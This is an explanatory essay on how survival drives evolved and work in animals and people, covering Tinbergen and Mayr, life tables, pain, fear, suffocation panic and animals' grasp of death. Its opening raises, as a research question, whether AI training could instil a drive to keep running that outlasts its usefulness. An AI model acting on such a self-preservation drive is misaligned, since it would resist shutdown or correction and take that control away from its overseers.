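# Survival drives and their evolutionary function: how a means to reproduction became an end, and whether AI training could do the same

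## Two ways to explain why an animal avoids death

A survival drive is a motive that tends to keep its owner alive, such as hunger, thirst, pain, fear of predators, the panic of suffocation or the human fear of death. Animals act on these motives as if staying alive mattered for its own sake. Evolutionary biologists instead explain the motives by treating survival as a means to reproduction. Animals that had them survived more often and so left more offspring, which inherited the motives. But survival has since become an end in itself. A frightened animal does not have its future offspring in mind, and people still fear death decades after the birth of their last child.

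Biologists and psychologists study how, and how completely, a means to reproduction becomes an end, and AI safety researchers have become interested too. Training, like natural selection, keeps whatever scores well by some measure, and it might leave an AI system with a drive to keep running that persists after it stops being useful. The comparison is only as good as the biology behind it, and the biology is easily confused. The question of why an animal avoids death has several correct answers, which people often mistake for competing ones.

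### Four questions about one gazelle

Suppose a Thomson's gazelle sees a cheetah and runs. In *On aims and methods of Ethology* (1963), the zoologist Niko Tinbergen sorted explanations of behaviour by whether they address what causes it, what survival value it has, how it develops in the individual, or how it evolved.

The causal explanation here concerns nerves and muscles, and neuroscientists have traced much of a comparable circuit in mice. A dark disc that grows overhead, as a diving hawk would, excites cells in the mouse's retina. These cells send signals to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure whose neurons fire more strongly the more salient the disc is. Those neurons excite others in the dorsal periaqueductal gray, also in the midbrain, and once the excitation passes a threshold the mouse runs. *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of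 Rasopathy syndromes*, a study of mice that model a group of genetic disorders, describes this pathway and reports that the mutant mice overreact to the disc. The neurons of the periaqueductal gray also set how vigorously the animal flees, according to Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024) in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*. Whether an animal flees at all depends on how great the danger is and what else the animal wants.

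Defensive responses develop partly through inheritance. *A specialized reciprocal connectivity suggests a link between the mechanisms* notes that rodents can freeze or flee from a visual threat they have never encountered. But experience adjusts the response. After an inescapable foot shock, mice keep a greater distance from a threat. To look for the change in the brain, *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity* recorded from the superior colliculus of 31 animals. Most of the cells that responded when a mouse sped up began firing before it sped up, and on the 21st day after the shock they fired even further ahead of the escape.

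A behavior's survival value is easier to guess than to prove. On flat ground, galloping gives prey the best chance of outlasting a hunt. Gazelles also stot, leaping repeatedly with all four legs stiff and together, but the benefit of this is less obvious. *Reactive anti-predator behavioral strategy shaped by predator characteristics*, a study of large mammals, lists several possible benefits of prey animals' responses to predators, including warning others, letting the predator know they have seen it, and advertising how fit they are. These are hypotheses, and Tinbergen insisted that biologists could test such hypotheses by experiment, as he had done with gulls that clear broken eggshells from the nest.

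Evolutionary history explains where the behaviour came from. *Pronking and bounding allow a fast escape across a grassland* describes how stotting evolved independently in several lineages, including the mule deer of North America, the Thomson's gazelle and the mara, a South American rodent. By contrast, evolution has conserved the midbrain circuit for looming threats.

None of these answers replaces another. If we had a complete wiring diagram of the gazelle's midbrain, we would still need to find out how running benefits the animal, and proof that runners outlive the rest wouldn't explain how a gazelle tells a cheetah from a bush. The questions overlap somewhat, though. Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, points out that survival value is one of the things that drive evolution, and that development has both a mechanism and effects on fitness. Tinbergen knew this and called his classification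 "pragmatic rather than logical".

The label "survival value" is also misleading, because survival matters in evolution only through reproduction. A gazelle that outran every cheetah for twenty years without breeding or helping its relatives would do nothing to spread its genes.

### Mayr's two kinds of cause

Two years before Tinbergen's paper, Ernst Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler in New Hampshire began flying south on 25 August. He gave four causes. The bird eats insects and would starve in a northern winter. Its species has evolved a genetic makeup that makes it migrate in response to certain signals, while the screech owl nesting next to it has not. The days had become short enough to make the warbler ready to leave. A mass of cold air came through that day.

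Mayr called the short days, the cold air and the bird's physiological state the proximate causes of the flight. He called the winter famine and the genetic disposition ultimate causes, meaning those that natural selection had built into the species over thousands of generations. He thought many heated arguments in biology came from one person giving a proximate cause, another giving an ultimate cause, and both supposing that they disagreed. He gave the example of the tadpole's legs, whose growth earlier writers had explained as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that thyroid extract makes legs grow at any age, even in a tadpole far too young to leave the water. Both statements are true, because the thyroid explains how the legs grow, and life on land explains why frogs have that thyroid response.

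Mayr's paper also dealt with purpose. He argued that an animal avoiding a predator, one of his examples, acts purposefully because it carries a program, roughly as a computer does. Natural selection has no purpose; it is a historical process in which some programs left more copies than others. Woodford (2016) argues in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* that biologists can therefore explain everything the warbler does without supposing that it has reproduction, or fitness, as a goal. They can explain the gazelle's behavior in the same way.

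Later biologists combined the two schemes. In *Tinbergen's four questions*, Nesse (2018) groups mechanism and development as proximate explanation, and evolutionary history and adaptive significance as evolutionary explanation. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, observes that biologists have been using "proximate" and "ultimate" for two different distinctions. Mayr mostly contrasted immediate causes with historical ones, while many of his successors contrast a mechanism with what it is good for. These distinctions differ because a trait can have a history without being good for anything, as when chance alone spreads a neutral variant through a small population. Haig recommended dropping "ultimate cause" as ambiguous.

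The word "cause" can also mislead. A gazelle runs because of a nervous system it inherited from ancestors whose running helped them reproduce, and the benefit of running comes too late to cause it. *More on how and why* (Kevin Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point, that functions are not causes. "Ultimate" is misleading too, because it suggests something deeper and more real than "proximate", as though the gazelle's fear hid a wish to breed. According to Nesse, Mayr himself came to prefer "evolutionary", but "ultimate" is still used in the literature. It is least misleading in the phrase "ultimate function", which means the contribution to reproduction that explains why selection kept a mechanism, whether or not any animal is motivated by it.

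### Terminal and instrumental goals

Philosophers and AI researchers use another pair of terms that is easily confused with Mayr's. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. A woman hurrying to the station to catch a train will stop hurrying if she learns that the train isn't running, because reaching the station was an instrumental goal. If she were walking fast for pleasure, the news would make no difference.

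The distinction concerns what moves an agent. Mayr's concerns how a biologist explains a trait. So the two can vary independently, and all four combinations occur:

| | A means to reproduction in function | No such function |
|---|---|---|
| **Terminal for the agent** | A gazelle runs because the cheetah frightens it | A collector wants a complete set of stamps |
| **Instrumental for the agent** | A father keeps off thin ice so that his children will not lose him | The collector saves money to buy the missing stamp |

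The gazelle's case is the one that matters here. For the gazelle, escaping the cheetah is an end in itself. Its evolutionary function is as a means to reproduction, because selection kept the fear through the offspring that frightened gazelles went on to have. The father's motive has a similar function but a different structure. He avoids danger for his children's sake, and without children he would need another reason to avoid it, or would simply be afraid like the gazelle.

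A neutered cat shows how little the terminal motive depends on its function. It runs from a dog as fast as any other cat, although running can no longer help it reproduce. Its reason for running never included a belief about having kittens, so it is not making a reasoning error when it runs.

The biological and psychological explanations in the table cannot be inferred from each other. Evolution favoured survival only as a means to reproduction, but an animal can still want to live once reproduction is over, as the cat does. Nor does an animal's desire to live for its own sake mean that evolution favoured survival for its own sake, as some simple arithmetic shows.

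### What "a means to reproduction" amounts to

Ecologists keep life tables, which record how many members of a population reach each age and how many offspring they have there. Write l(x) for the chance that a newborn reaches age x, and m(x) for the number of offspring that an animal of age x produces. The expected lifetime number of offspring is then

R0 = Σ l(x)m(x),

the sum, over all ages, of the chance of getting there multiplied by what happens on arrival. Take an invented species that breeds at ages one and two and has stopped by age three:

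| Age x | l(x) | m(x) | l(x)m(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

R0 is 1.5. Suppose a mutation makes the animals quicker to flee, so that the share of those alive at age one that reach age two rises from half to seven in ten. That raises l(2) by 0.1, to 0.35, and R0 rises to 1.7. More animals reach age three as well, but this adds nothing to R0 because m(3) is zero. A different mutation might help only the old, raising l(3) from 0.12 to 0.22. R0 would stay at 1.5, so selection would not favor the mutation. An increase in survival to a given age raises R0 in proportion to the number of offspring animals have at that age.

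Protection early in life is worth more, because every animal that breeds later must first survive that period. If the chance of reaching age one rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and later risks stay the same, R0 becomes 1.8.

Selection can also work against a trait that lengthens life. Suppose the quick-fleeing animals spend so much time on the lookout that they feed poorly and have 1.6 offspring at each breeding age instead of 2. R0 is then 0.8 plus 0.56, or 1.36. They live longer on average than the original animals but leave fewer offspring, so the trait will tend to disappear. Survival is instrumental in function in the exact sense that l(x) enters the sum only as a multiplier of m(x).

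The sum leaves out timing, although in a growing population an early offspring contributes more than a late one. It also leaves out relatives. If an old female helps her daughters raise their young, selection can favour her survival to age three through its effect on her daughters' offspring. The zero in the table holds only if the old do not help their kin.

R0 is also an average over all animals with a certain design, not a score for one animal. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objects to treating fitness as the number of offspring an individual happens to have. Lightning may kill the best runner in the herd before it breeds, but that doesn't make its design worse. Calling a trait an adaptation means claiming that it spread in the past because its design had an advantage over the alternatives, whether or not it is useful today.

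### Executing adaptations

Fitness can therefore explain a motive without being part of it. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides made a general claim of this, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection changes how common various mechanisms are, according to how they affected reproduction over many generations. Each animal then runs the mechanisms it has, and selection cannot adjust its behaviour to suit the situation it is in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took up the claim in 2007 and popularised it among people who think about AI.

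Taste is the usual example. Human taste was fitted to a world in which calories were scarce, so people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins still like cheeseburgers. If taste maximised fitness, they would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Survival drives misfire in the same way. A hedgehog rolls into a ball when danger approaches, which works well against a fox and badly against a car. It has no mechanism for checking whether rolling up still prevents death or helps it reproduce.

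One can object that this is a false choice. A chess program only executes instructions, but we can sensibly say that it tries to win, because executing them is how it tries. In the same way, an animal might maximise its fitness by executing its adaptations. The objection has some merit. Laland and colleagues, who criticise much of standard evolutionary theory, accept the biologist Alan Grafen's mathematical result that natural selection leads organisms to act *as if* they were maximising inclusive fitness, which includes effects on relatives.

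But the "as if" holds only under certain conditions. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) identify the important one in *The Past Explains the Present*: except by luck, animals behave adaptively only when present conditions resemble those in which selection designed their adaptations. A typical chess program can find a good reply to a position nobody has ever seen, because it scores the positions it might reach and picks its move by the score. The hedgehog does not score its options by how many offspring they would lead to. While foxes are the main danger, an observer could not tell a fitness-maximiser from an animal that simply rolls into a ball. The difference shows on a road, where rolling into a ball does not protect the animal from cars.

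### Whether causation runs both ways

In the account so far, causation runs in one direction. The environment exerts selection, selection shapes the genes, and the genes, with some help from the surroundings, build an animal that flees. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) argue in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* that Mayr mistook this special case for the rule. His example of bird migration fits the one-way account because birds do not cause the winter they migrate to escape. But a peahen's taste in tails, which is partly formed by her own development and experience, is a proximate cause of her choice of mate and also exerts selection on the peacock's tail. The tail in turn exerts selection on the taste. Earthworms alter the soil they live in, and the altered soil then affects which earthworms do best.

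Their human examples bear directly on survival. By clearing land and planting crops, people made breeding grounds for mosquitoes and exposed themselves to malaria. The disease selected for genes that confer resistance, and people also learned to make insecticide, which changed the risk again. In life-table terms, what the members of a species do and learn helps set l(x). Gazelles and cheetahs probably fit the pattern too, since faster gazelles favour faster cheetahs and vice versa.

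Development can also affect which variants are available to selection. Sticklebacks in lakes that formed after the last ice age have repeatedly lost their pelvic bones. In their 2013 reply, Laland and colleagues favour the explanation that one control gene is unusually prone to mutate, so the same change kept arising in isolated populations. If so, an explanation of why these fish lack the bones has to include how they develop, which Mayr had treated as purely proximate.

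Several critics answered that none of this undermines the distinction. Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, argue that Laland and colleagues rely on the terms they attack, and that standard theory already covered their cases. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, a paper on people's willingness to punish cheats at their own expense, adds that the feedback happens in sequence. A mechanism changes the environment, and the changed environment then selects among mechanisms, so biologists can still separate the steps. Gardner (2013), in *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design*, attributes the dispute to an overly literal reading of Mayr. For Gardner, an ultimate explanation gives a trait's adaptive rationale rather than the full history of the lineage.

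Laland and colleagues already agreed that how and why questions call for different, complementary answers, and they had used both of Mayr's terms to describe the peacock. They reject the inference that because development is proximate, it is irrelevant to evolution, and the critics' replies do little to defend that inference. Hazelwood (2023), in *An Emerging Dilemma for Reciprocal Causation*, finds a weakness in a stronger version of Laland and colleagues' view. Hazelwood argues that organisms and environments undoubtedly affect each other, but that it does not follow that natural selection and the activities of organisms cause each other as processes, because selection happens to populations and is made up of what individuals do.

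The dispute changes little about how to explain the gazelle's fear, because the fear and its usefulness are still distinct whichever way causation runs. It may matter more for people. Laland and colleagues count cultural evolution, in which ideas and practices spread by teaching and imitation, as a possible source of design in its own right, while many of their opponents treat culture as just another proximate mechanism. If Laland and colleagues are right, explaining the human fear of death only by genes and predators could leave out part of the history.

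## How pain, fear and breathlessness keep an animal alive

An animal has separate sets of nerves for detecting damage to its body, predators and bad air, and each set responds to a cue that usually meant danger to its ancestors. People have much the same mechanisms, but a few people were born without one or have lost it. Because these people can still understand that something is dangerous, their cases show what the missing mechanism adds to that understanding.

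### From injury to pain

Pain starts in nociceptors, nerve cells whose endings in the skin and other tissues respond to stimuli strong enough to do damage, such as a hard pinch or a burn. The stimulus makes sodium flow into the cell through channels in its membrane, and the cell sends an electrical signal to the spinal cord. Circuits there can pull the limb away without input from the brain.

Some nociceptors conduct quickly and others slowly. *Central role for fast nociceptors in mechanical nocifensive behavior and sensitization* (2026) found that the fast ones can produce the withdrawal reflex by themselves. When the researchers activated them in the sole of a mouse's paw, the mouse withdrew that paw in a small, precise movement. It licked or guarded the paw only after repeated stimulation. A well-aimed reflex therefore probably doesn't need signals from touch fibres, though the researchers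 could not rule out that they had activated a few of those too. An earlier experiment had suggested that touch signals were necessary, because activating a narrower group of fast nociceptors made mice also pull back the opposite paw and often jump.

A reflex pulls a paw off a thorn, but an animal rests a broken leg because pain is unpleasant. That unpleasantness depends on the brain, including the amygdala, a structure deep in each temporal lobe. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which researchers silenced certain amygdala neurons in mice. The mice still detected harmful stimuli but showed less of the behaviour that pain normally motivates.

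Animals and people also learn from pain. They soon become anxious about whatever came just before it, so the next time they can act before the damage happens. Throughout this process, the nervous system responds to tissue damage or signs of it, without having to work out whether the damage threatens the animal's life. A dentist's drill hurts although it does the patient good, and a tumour can grow for years without hurting.

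### People who cannot feel pain

The research in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) began with a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals in street performances, and felt no pain. He died at about fourteen, after jumping off the roof of a house, before the researchers could examine him.

They went on to study six children, aged four to fourteen, in three families from northern Pakistan. None had ever felt pain anywhere in the body. The children could feel touch, warmth, cold, tickling and pressure. When a doctor squeezed the Achilles tendon, they felt the squeeze but did not mind it. All six had bitten their lips or tongues badly in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had broken bones or bone infections, which doctors diagnosed only later,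 when the child was limping or had stopped using a limb.

Each family carried a different mutation in SCN9A, the gene for a sodium channel abundant in nociceptors. The researchers put normal and mutant versions of the gene into cultured kidney cells. The normal channel carried a current more than a hundred times the background level, while the three mutant versions carried no more than background. Without a working channel, the children's nociceptors probably could not signal properly, and that signaling is the first step in feeling pain.

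Geneticists have since found many more families like these. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* counts over thirty mutations that disable the channel in people. *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs* describes two littermates with a probable mutation in the same gene. The dogs did not react to painful stimuli and had fractures and burns.

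The children were of normal intelligence, and the older ones knew what ought to hurt, even pretending to be in pain after football tackles. Yet all six had frequent cuts and bruises. We can learn little about the value of knowledge from the bitten tongues, since toddlers know nothing about wounds. But the boy on the roof was old enough to know that falls injure people. Cox and colleagues think he, like others with such conditions, had never learned to avoid severe risks because nothing had ever hurt.

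The condition's effect on lifespan is less certain. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), Nesse states, relying on a 1963 source, that people born without pain die in early adulthood. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* also lists accumulated injuries among the causes of affected children's reduced life expectancy. However, Cox and colleagues reported no increase in early deaths in the families they studied. They were comparing the children with mice that lack the channel throughout the body, which stop feeding and die soon after birth. The oldest child they examined was fourteen, so their remark does not tell us what happens in adulthood. Missing pain may also not explain every early death in the older reports, because some of the genetic disorders that abolish pain also prevent sweating and cause fevers.

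### Fear of a threat

Fear acts earlier than pain, before anything touches the animal. A mouse that sees a dark disc looming overhead may freeze or run. Running involves the superior colliculus and the dorsal periaqueductal gray. *PAG-dependent defensive strategy selection*, a 2026 study, notes that rodents switch between the two responses depending on how great the threat seems, where they are and what they have experienced.

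The switching point can differ between close relatives. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, compared prairie deer mice, which live in dense vegetation, with oldfield mice, which live in the open. They showed both species a looming disc and varied its contrast with the background.

| Contrast of the disc | Prairie deer mice that fled | Oldfield mice that fled |
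|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| 72% | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| 100% | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |

Most mice of both species froze at the faint disc and fled from the strongest one. At intermediate strength, nearly all the prairie mice fled while most of the oldfield mice stayed still. The species also differed in their response to an unpleasant sound, which made 12 of 24 prairie mice run but only 1 of 19 oldfield mice. All the mice grew up in the laboratory, so encounters with hawks cannot explain the difference.

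The researchers then looked for its source in the brain. Cells in the upper layer of the superior colliculus, which receives signals from the eye, were equally sensitive to contrast in both species. But stimulating neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray made prairie mice speed up and had no such effect on oldfield mice. When the researchers reduced the activity of those neurons in prairie mice, the animals took about as long to flee as oldfield mice do. Natural selection had apparently changed how readily the mice run from a threat they detect, while leaving detection itself unchanged. Hopi Hoekstra, one of the study's lead scientists, says in VIB's *Scientists discover brain switch that controls freeze-or-flight survival instincts* that selection often adjusts existing circuits instead of building new ones.

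*The neural circuits of innate fear*, a review, concludes that animals process different kinds of threat, such as the sight and the smell of a predator, in separate circuits, though they seem to use a shared system to remember them. Learned threats may involve further parts of the brain. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A corticostriatal circuit mediates the switching of defensive responses*, taught mice to fear a sequence of two tones and traced the switch between freezing and flight to a circuit that runs from the cortex to the striatum. A mouse's threat detectors respond to particular signs of danger rather than to danger itself, so a harmless picture on a screen, such as the looming disc, can set one off.

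### A woman without fear

A woman known as S.M. has almost no working amygdala on either side of her brain because of a rare illness called Urbach-Wiethe disease. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten her when she was 44.

The researchers first took S.M. to an exotic pet shop. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them. In the shop she held one for over three minutes, rubbing its scales and touching its tongue, and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked fifteen times to touch the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they might bite. She also reached for a tarantula, and someone had to stop her. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch an animal she knew was dangerous, she said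 she was curious.

In a haunted house, she walked ahead of a group of strangers and called to them to follow. The actors dressed as monsters did not scare her, and she frightened one of them by poking the actor in the head. Frightening films didn't scare her either, though she said most people would find them scary. Other films made her laugh or shout in disgust, so she could still feel other emotions.

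People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she nearly died in an attack at home. Feinstein and colleagues attribute some of this to her trouble noticing threats and learning to avoid them, but she also lives in a poor, high-crime area, and a single case cannot separate the two causes. The pet shop is better evidence because there she could have kept away and knew why she should. Like the children who felt no pain, she knew about the danger but lacked the motive that normally comes with that knowledge.

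### The carbon dioxide alarm

The body produces carbon dioxide and gets rid of it by breathing. If something blocks the airway, the gas builds up in the blood and makes it more acidic. Sensors in the brainstem detect this, and the person breathes harder, then begins to panic if the buildup continues. Some researchers propose that this response evolved as a suffocation alarm.

The alarm responds mainly to carbon dioxide and much less to a lack of oxygen, although the lack of oxygen is what kills. *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* describes volunteers who became anxious and watchful when they breathed air with 7.5% carbon dioxide and a normal amount of oxygen for twenty minutes. Pilots at high altitude, by contrast, can grow confused from lack of oxygen without feeling that they are suffocating. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*,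 Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007) gave 64 healthy people air with 0, 9, 17.5 or 35% carbon dioxide, and the more carbon dioxide they inhaled, the closer their feelings came to panic.

Feinstein and other researchers at Iowa gave the strongest of these mixtures to S.M. and two other women with damage to both amygdalae. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), S.M. showed no fear as the doctors prepared her, but within seconds of one deep breath she was crying for help. All three women gasped, tried to tear off their masks and afterwards described a panic that was new to them. Only three of twelve healthy volunteers panicked.

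The researchers suggest that a healthy amygdala may normally hold panic back, but their evidence comes from very few people. Six of the fifteen participants panicked, including all three patients. If amygdala damage made no difference, all three patients would be among the six about 4% of the time by chance. The finding that people can panic without a working amygdala is much firmer, since one clear case would be enough to establish it.

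The result surprised John Wemmie, the study's senior author, who had found that the amygdala detects carbon dioxide in mice. *Acid–base dysregulation and chemosensory mechanisms in panic disorder* describes how inhaled carbon dioxide makes the mouse amygdala acidic enough to open a particular channel in its neurons. Mice without the channel react less fearfully to the gas, and when researchers restored the channel in the amygdala, the mice froze again. But mice without the channel also showed less fear in tests unrelated to breathing, so it is not part of a dedicated suffocation alarm. The amygdala may well contribute to the alarm in people too, without being necessary for it.

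Many of the healthy volunteers sweated and their hearts sped up in anticipation of the gas, but S.M. and the other two patients stayed calm until they inhaled it. If one general drive to survive lay behind both the fear of a knife and the fear of suffocation, S.M.'s loss of the first should have weakened the second, but the fear of suffocation was intact.

### Defensive circuits and felt fear

The word "fear" can mean what a frightened animal does or what it feels. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) argues that scientists should keep the two apart. On LeDoux's account, information about a threat takes two routes from the senses. One leads to the amygdala, which sets off freezing or flight and speeds up the heart. The other leads to circuits in the cortex, which produce the conscious feeling. A person who runs from a bear usually feels afraid, but the feeling doesn't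 start the running. LeDoux calls the circuit through the amygdala a "defensive survival circuit" and reserves "fear" for the feeling. LeDoux, who helped to map the amygdala's part in learned responses to threats, dislikes hearing it called the brain's fear centre.

Some of the evidence comes from images of threats shown too briefly for people to notice. These images can activate the amygdala and cause a bodily reaction while the person reports no fear. Patients with blindsight, who respond to things they are not aware of seeing, show similar reactions. LeDoux points out that people with amygdala damage can still feel fear under some conditions.

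Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, reject the idea that separate systems produce fear behaviour and the feeling of fear. They propose that a central fear generator, of which the amygdala is a major part, produces the behaviour, the bodily changes and the feeling together. If the two systems were independent, they argue, amygdala damage should remove the behaviour and leave the feeling. S.M. showed neither in the haunted house, but she showed both when she inhaled carbon dioxide. They think she could still respond to the gas because the most immediate threats depend more on the periaqueductal gray, which she still has. They know of no case of felt fear without a bodily reaction. To explain the results with unseen images, they suggest that a feeling needs a stronger signal from the generator than a change in heart rate does.

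S.M.'s case counts against a complete separation, but it leaves open where the feeling arises. The cortex might build it partly from signals of the body's reaction, and in the haunted house S.M. had no such reaction. Experiments on animals cannot settle the question. Tinbergen, whom LeDoux quotes, warned that calling another species hungry or afraid is "merely a guess about the possible nature of the animal's subjective state". *Affect before diagnosis*, a 2026 paper on emotion in psychiatry, accepts that this problem remains, and says both sides agree that circuits below the cortex drive defensive behaviour.

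That agreement is enough to explain how such behaviour keeps an animal alive. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia*, a 2026 review, reports that animals can carry out coordinated fight-or-flight behaviour without any input from above the brainstem. Whatever the gazelle feels, it does not need an idea of death to escape.

### Why most alarms are false

A cue only makes danger more or less likely. Nesse gives the example of an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. If the impala runs, it pays the cost of running, C, whether or not there is a lion. If it stays, it pays nothing when there is no lion and suffers a much larger loss, L, when there is one. With p as the probability of a lion, the expected cost of staying is p × L. Assuming that running gives complete protection, the impala does better to run whenever

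p > C/L.

Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn toast so that it will also go off in a real fire. Suppose that fleeing uses 300 kilocalories and an attack does damage equivalent to 300,000 kilocalories on average. The impala should then flee whenever the chance of an attack is at least 300/300,000, or one in a thousand. If it flees from a thousand noises that each carry exactly that chance, about 999 of the flights will be false alarms, but it was right to run every time. Selection can produce this behaviour without the animal calculating anything, by favouring animals whose nervous systems react at close to the best threshold.

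Most noises are not exactly at the threshold, however. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives a shorter example with a threshold of one in a hundred and concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms. That figure is strictly correct only for cues at the threshold. Some cues are far more likely to signal danger, so fewer of the flights they trigger are false alarms. The overall share of false alarms depends on how common real danger is and how well the cues distinguish it from harmless events.

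The 2005 paper works through such a case. One noise in ten comes from a predator. The loudness of harmless noises follows one bell curve and that of dangerous noises follows another, with averages two standard deviations apart. With the best threshold, the animal flees from 99.96% of predators but also from 91.3% of harmless noises, so 89% of its flights are false alarms. The table applies these assumptions to 10,000 noises and compares the best rule with two others.

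| When the animal runs | Flights | False alarms | Predators missed | Total cost in kilocalories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the chance of a predator exceeds 1 in 1,000 | About 9,200 | About 8,200 | Fewer than 1 | 2.9 million |
| When a predator is more likely than not | About 620 | About 160 | About 540 | 162 million |
| Always | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 3 million |

The animal that waits until danger is more likely than not has far fewer false alarms, but its total losses are more than fifty times as high. An animal that runs from everything loses only slightly more than one that follows the best rule. Nesse found that false alarms greatly outnumber real ones whenever the defence itself causes a small enough loss. He recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that the calculations were hard to believe at first.

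These numbers are illustrative. Nesse could find no measurements of how well real animals' cues separate danger from noise. Animals are not constantly in flight, so the two must usually be easier to tell apart than in the example. But even if the averages are four standard deviations apart instead of two, 65% of flights are still false alarms.

Kilocalories are also a proxy for lost offspring, and the more offspring an animal stands to lose by fleeing, the less readily it should flee. This might explain why oldfield mice have a higher threshold for running. A hawk may easily see a mouse running across an open field, which would make false alarms more harmful and raise the best threshold for running. Baier and colleagues did not measure that harm.

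Nesse and Schulkin apply the principle to pain. A little too much pain usually does far less harm than too little, so they regard much apparently excessive pain as normal. They add that repeated damage lowers the threshold for pain, which makes sense if a body that keeps getting hurt is probably still in a harmful situation.

Fear adjusts in the same way. An animal that repeatedly meets a cue without coming to harm reacts less, while one that keeps having narrow escapes reacts sooner. Nesse thinks this adjustment can go wrong in panic disorder, where an attack with no external cause lowers the threshold for fear as a real danger would, making another attack more likely. Some patients then stay at home for weeks. Simple phobias are easier to treat. The patient stays near the feared thing until the fear subsides, which usually works if each exposure lasts from many minutes to hours, but not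 if it is brief.

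## Whether evolution produced a fear of death itself

A patient lying awake before an operation seems to fear death, but a hare running from a fox may fear only the fox. Reacting to things that tend to kill is different from understanding that one can die, and a person could understand that without dreading it. The mechanisms that make an animal flee, pull back a burnt paw or gasp for air need no idea of death, so they are poor evidence that evolution produced a fear of death itself.

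### What animals understand about death

Ants carry their dead out of the nest. They also carry out anything researchers have sprayed with oleic acid, a chemical that dead ants give off, even a live, moving ant. Rats bury anaesthetised companions and pieces of wood that smell of chemicals from a decaying carcass. The philosopher Susana Monsó (2019), in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, concludes that ants and rats can pick out the dead without understanding what being dead means.

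Children come to understand death gradually. Developmental psychologists test whether a child knows that death stops the body and mind from working, is permanent, happens to all living things, will happen to the child too, cannot be put off forever, has causes, and comes at an unpredictable time. Children take about ten years on average to learn all this, and very young ones think death can be undone, like sleep. Monsó argues that an animal needs only the first two ideas, loss of function and permanence, to have a minimal concept of death. Inevitability, for example, isn't needed, because "dead" would mean the same thing even if doctors could postpone death forever.

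By this standard, Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró expect many species to have the concept (*Death is common, so is understanding it*, 2020). An animal has to know how creatures of a certain kind usually behave, notice that one of them has stopped, and give up expecting it to start again. Predators have many chances to learn this and good reason to, because prey that only looks dead may lash out. The Virginia opossum provides indirect evidence. When it plays dead, its tongue turns blue and its glands produce a smell of rot. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró argue that these features have nothing in common except that corpses have them, so the predators that the display evolved to fool must have a concept of death.

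However, a predator that had only learned to avoid rotten meat would be fooled too. Thomason and Allen (2026) remark in *Susana Monsó's Playing Possum*, a review of Monsó's later book, that the opossum imitates specifically a dead animal too rotten to eat. They also question the account of permanence. Dolphins sometimes hold up an ailing companion until it recovers, and they must then start expecting normal behaviour from it again. An animal that can revise its expectations in both directions may stop expecting a corpse to move without thinking the change is permanent.

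Much of the field evidence concerns primates that carry dead infants. *Post-mortem infant-directed behaviours in wild Guinea baboons* (Avilés de Diego, Dal Pesco and Fischer, 2026) draws on twelve years of observations in Senegal. Of 64 infants that died in their first year, 22 were carried afterwards, nearly always by the mother. At first the mothers held and groomed the bodies carefully. As the corpses decomposed, some mothers dragged them over rocks, and in six cases a baboon ate part of the body. None of the animals showed visible distress. The paper calls the behaviour "cue-driven, rather than concept-driven", meaning that the features of an infant that prompt care fade and features that prompt eating take over. The baboons also groom prey they have killed, so fur alone may prompt grooming.

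These observations are stronger evidence against grief than against understanding. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró separate the two, since an animal can know that another is dead and not care, and a mother can know that her infant is dead and still want to hold it, as many human parents do after a stillbirth. Even so, carrying a corpse is weak evidence for a concept of death when simpler explanations fit. Avilés de Diego and colleagues suggest measuring mothers' stress hormones as a better test. If a mother understands death, her stress should rise whether her infant vanishes or she still has its body. If it rises only when the infant vanishes, separation is the likelier cause. Observations of Barbary macaques hint at separation, because mothers were silent while they could carry their dead infants but kept calling once the bodies had been taken away.

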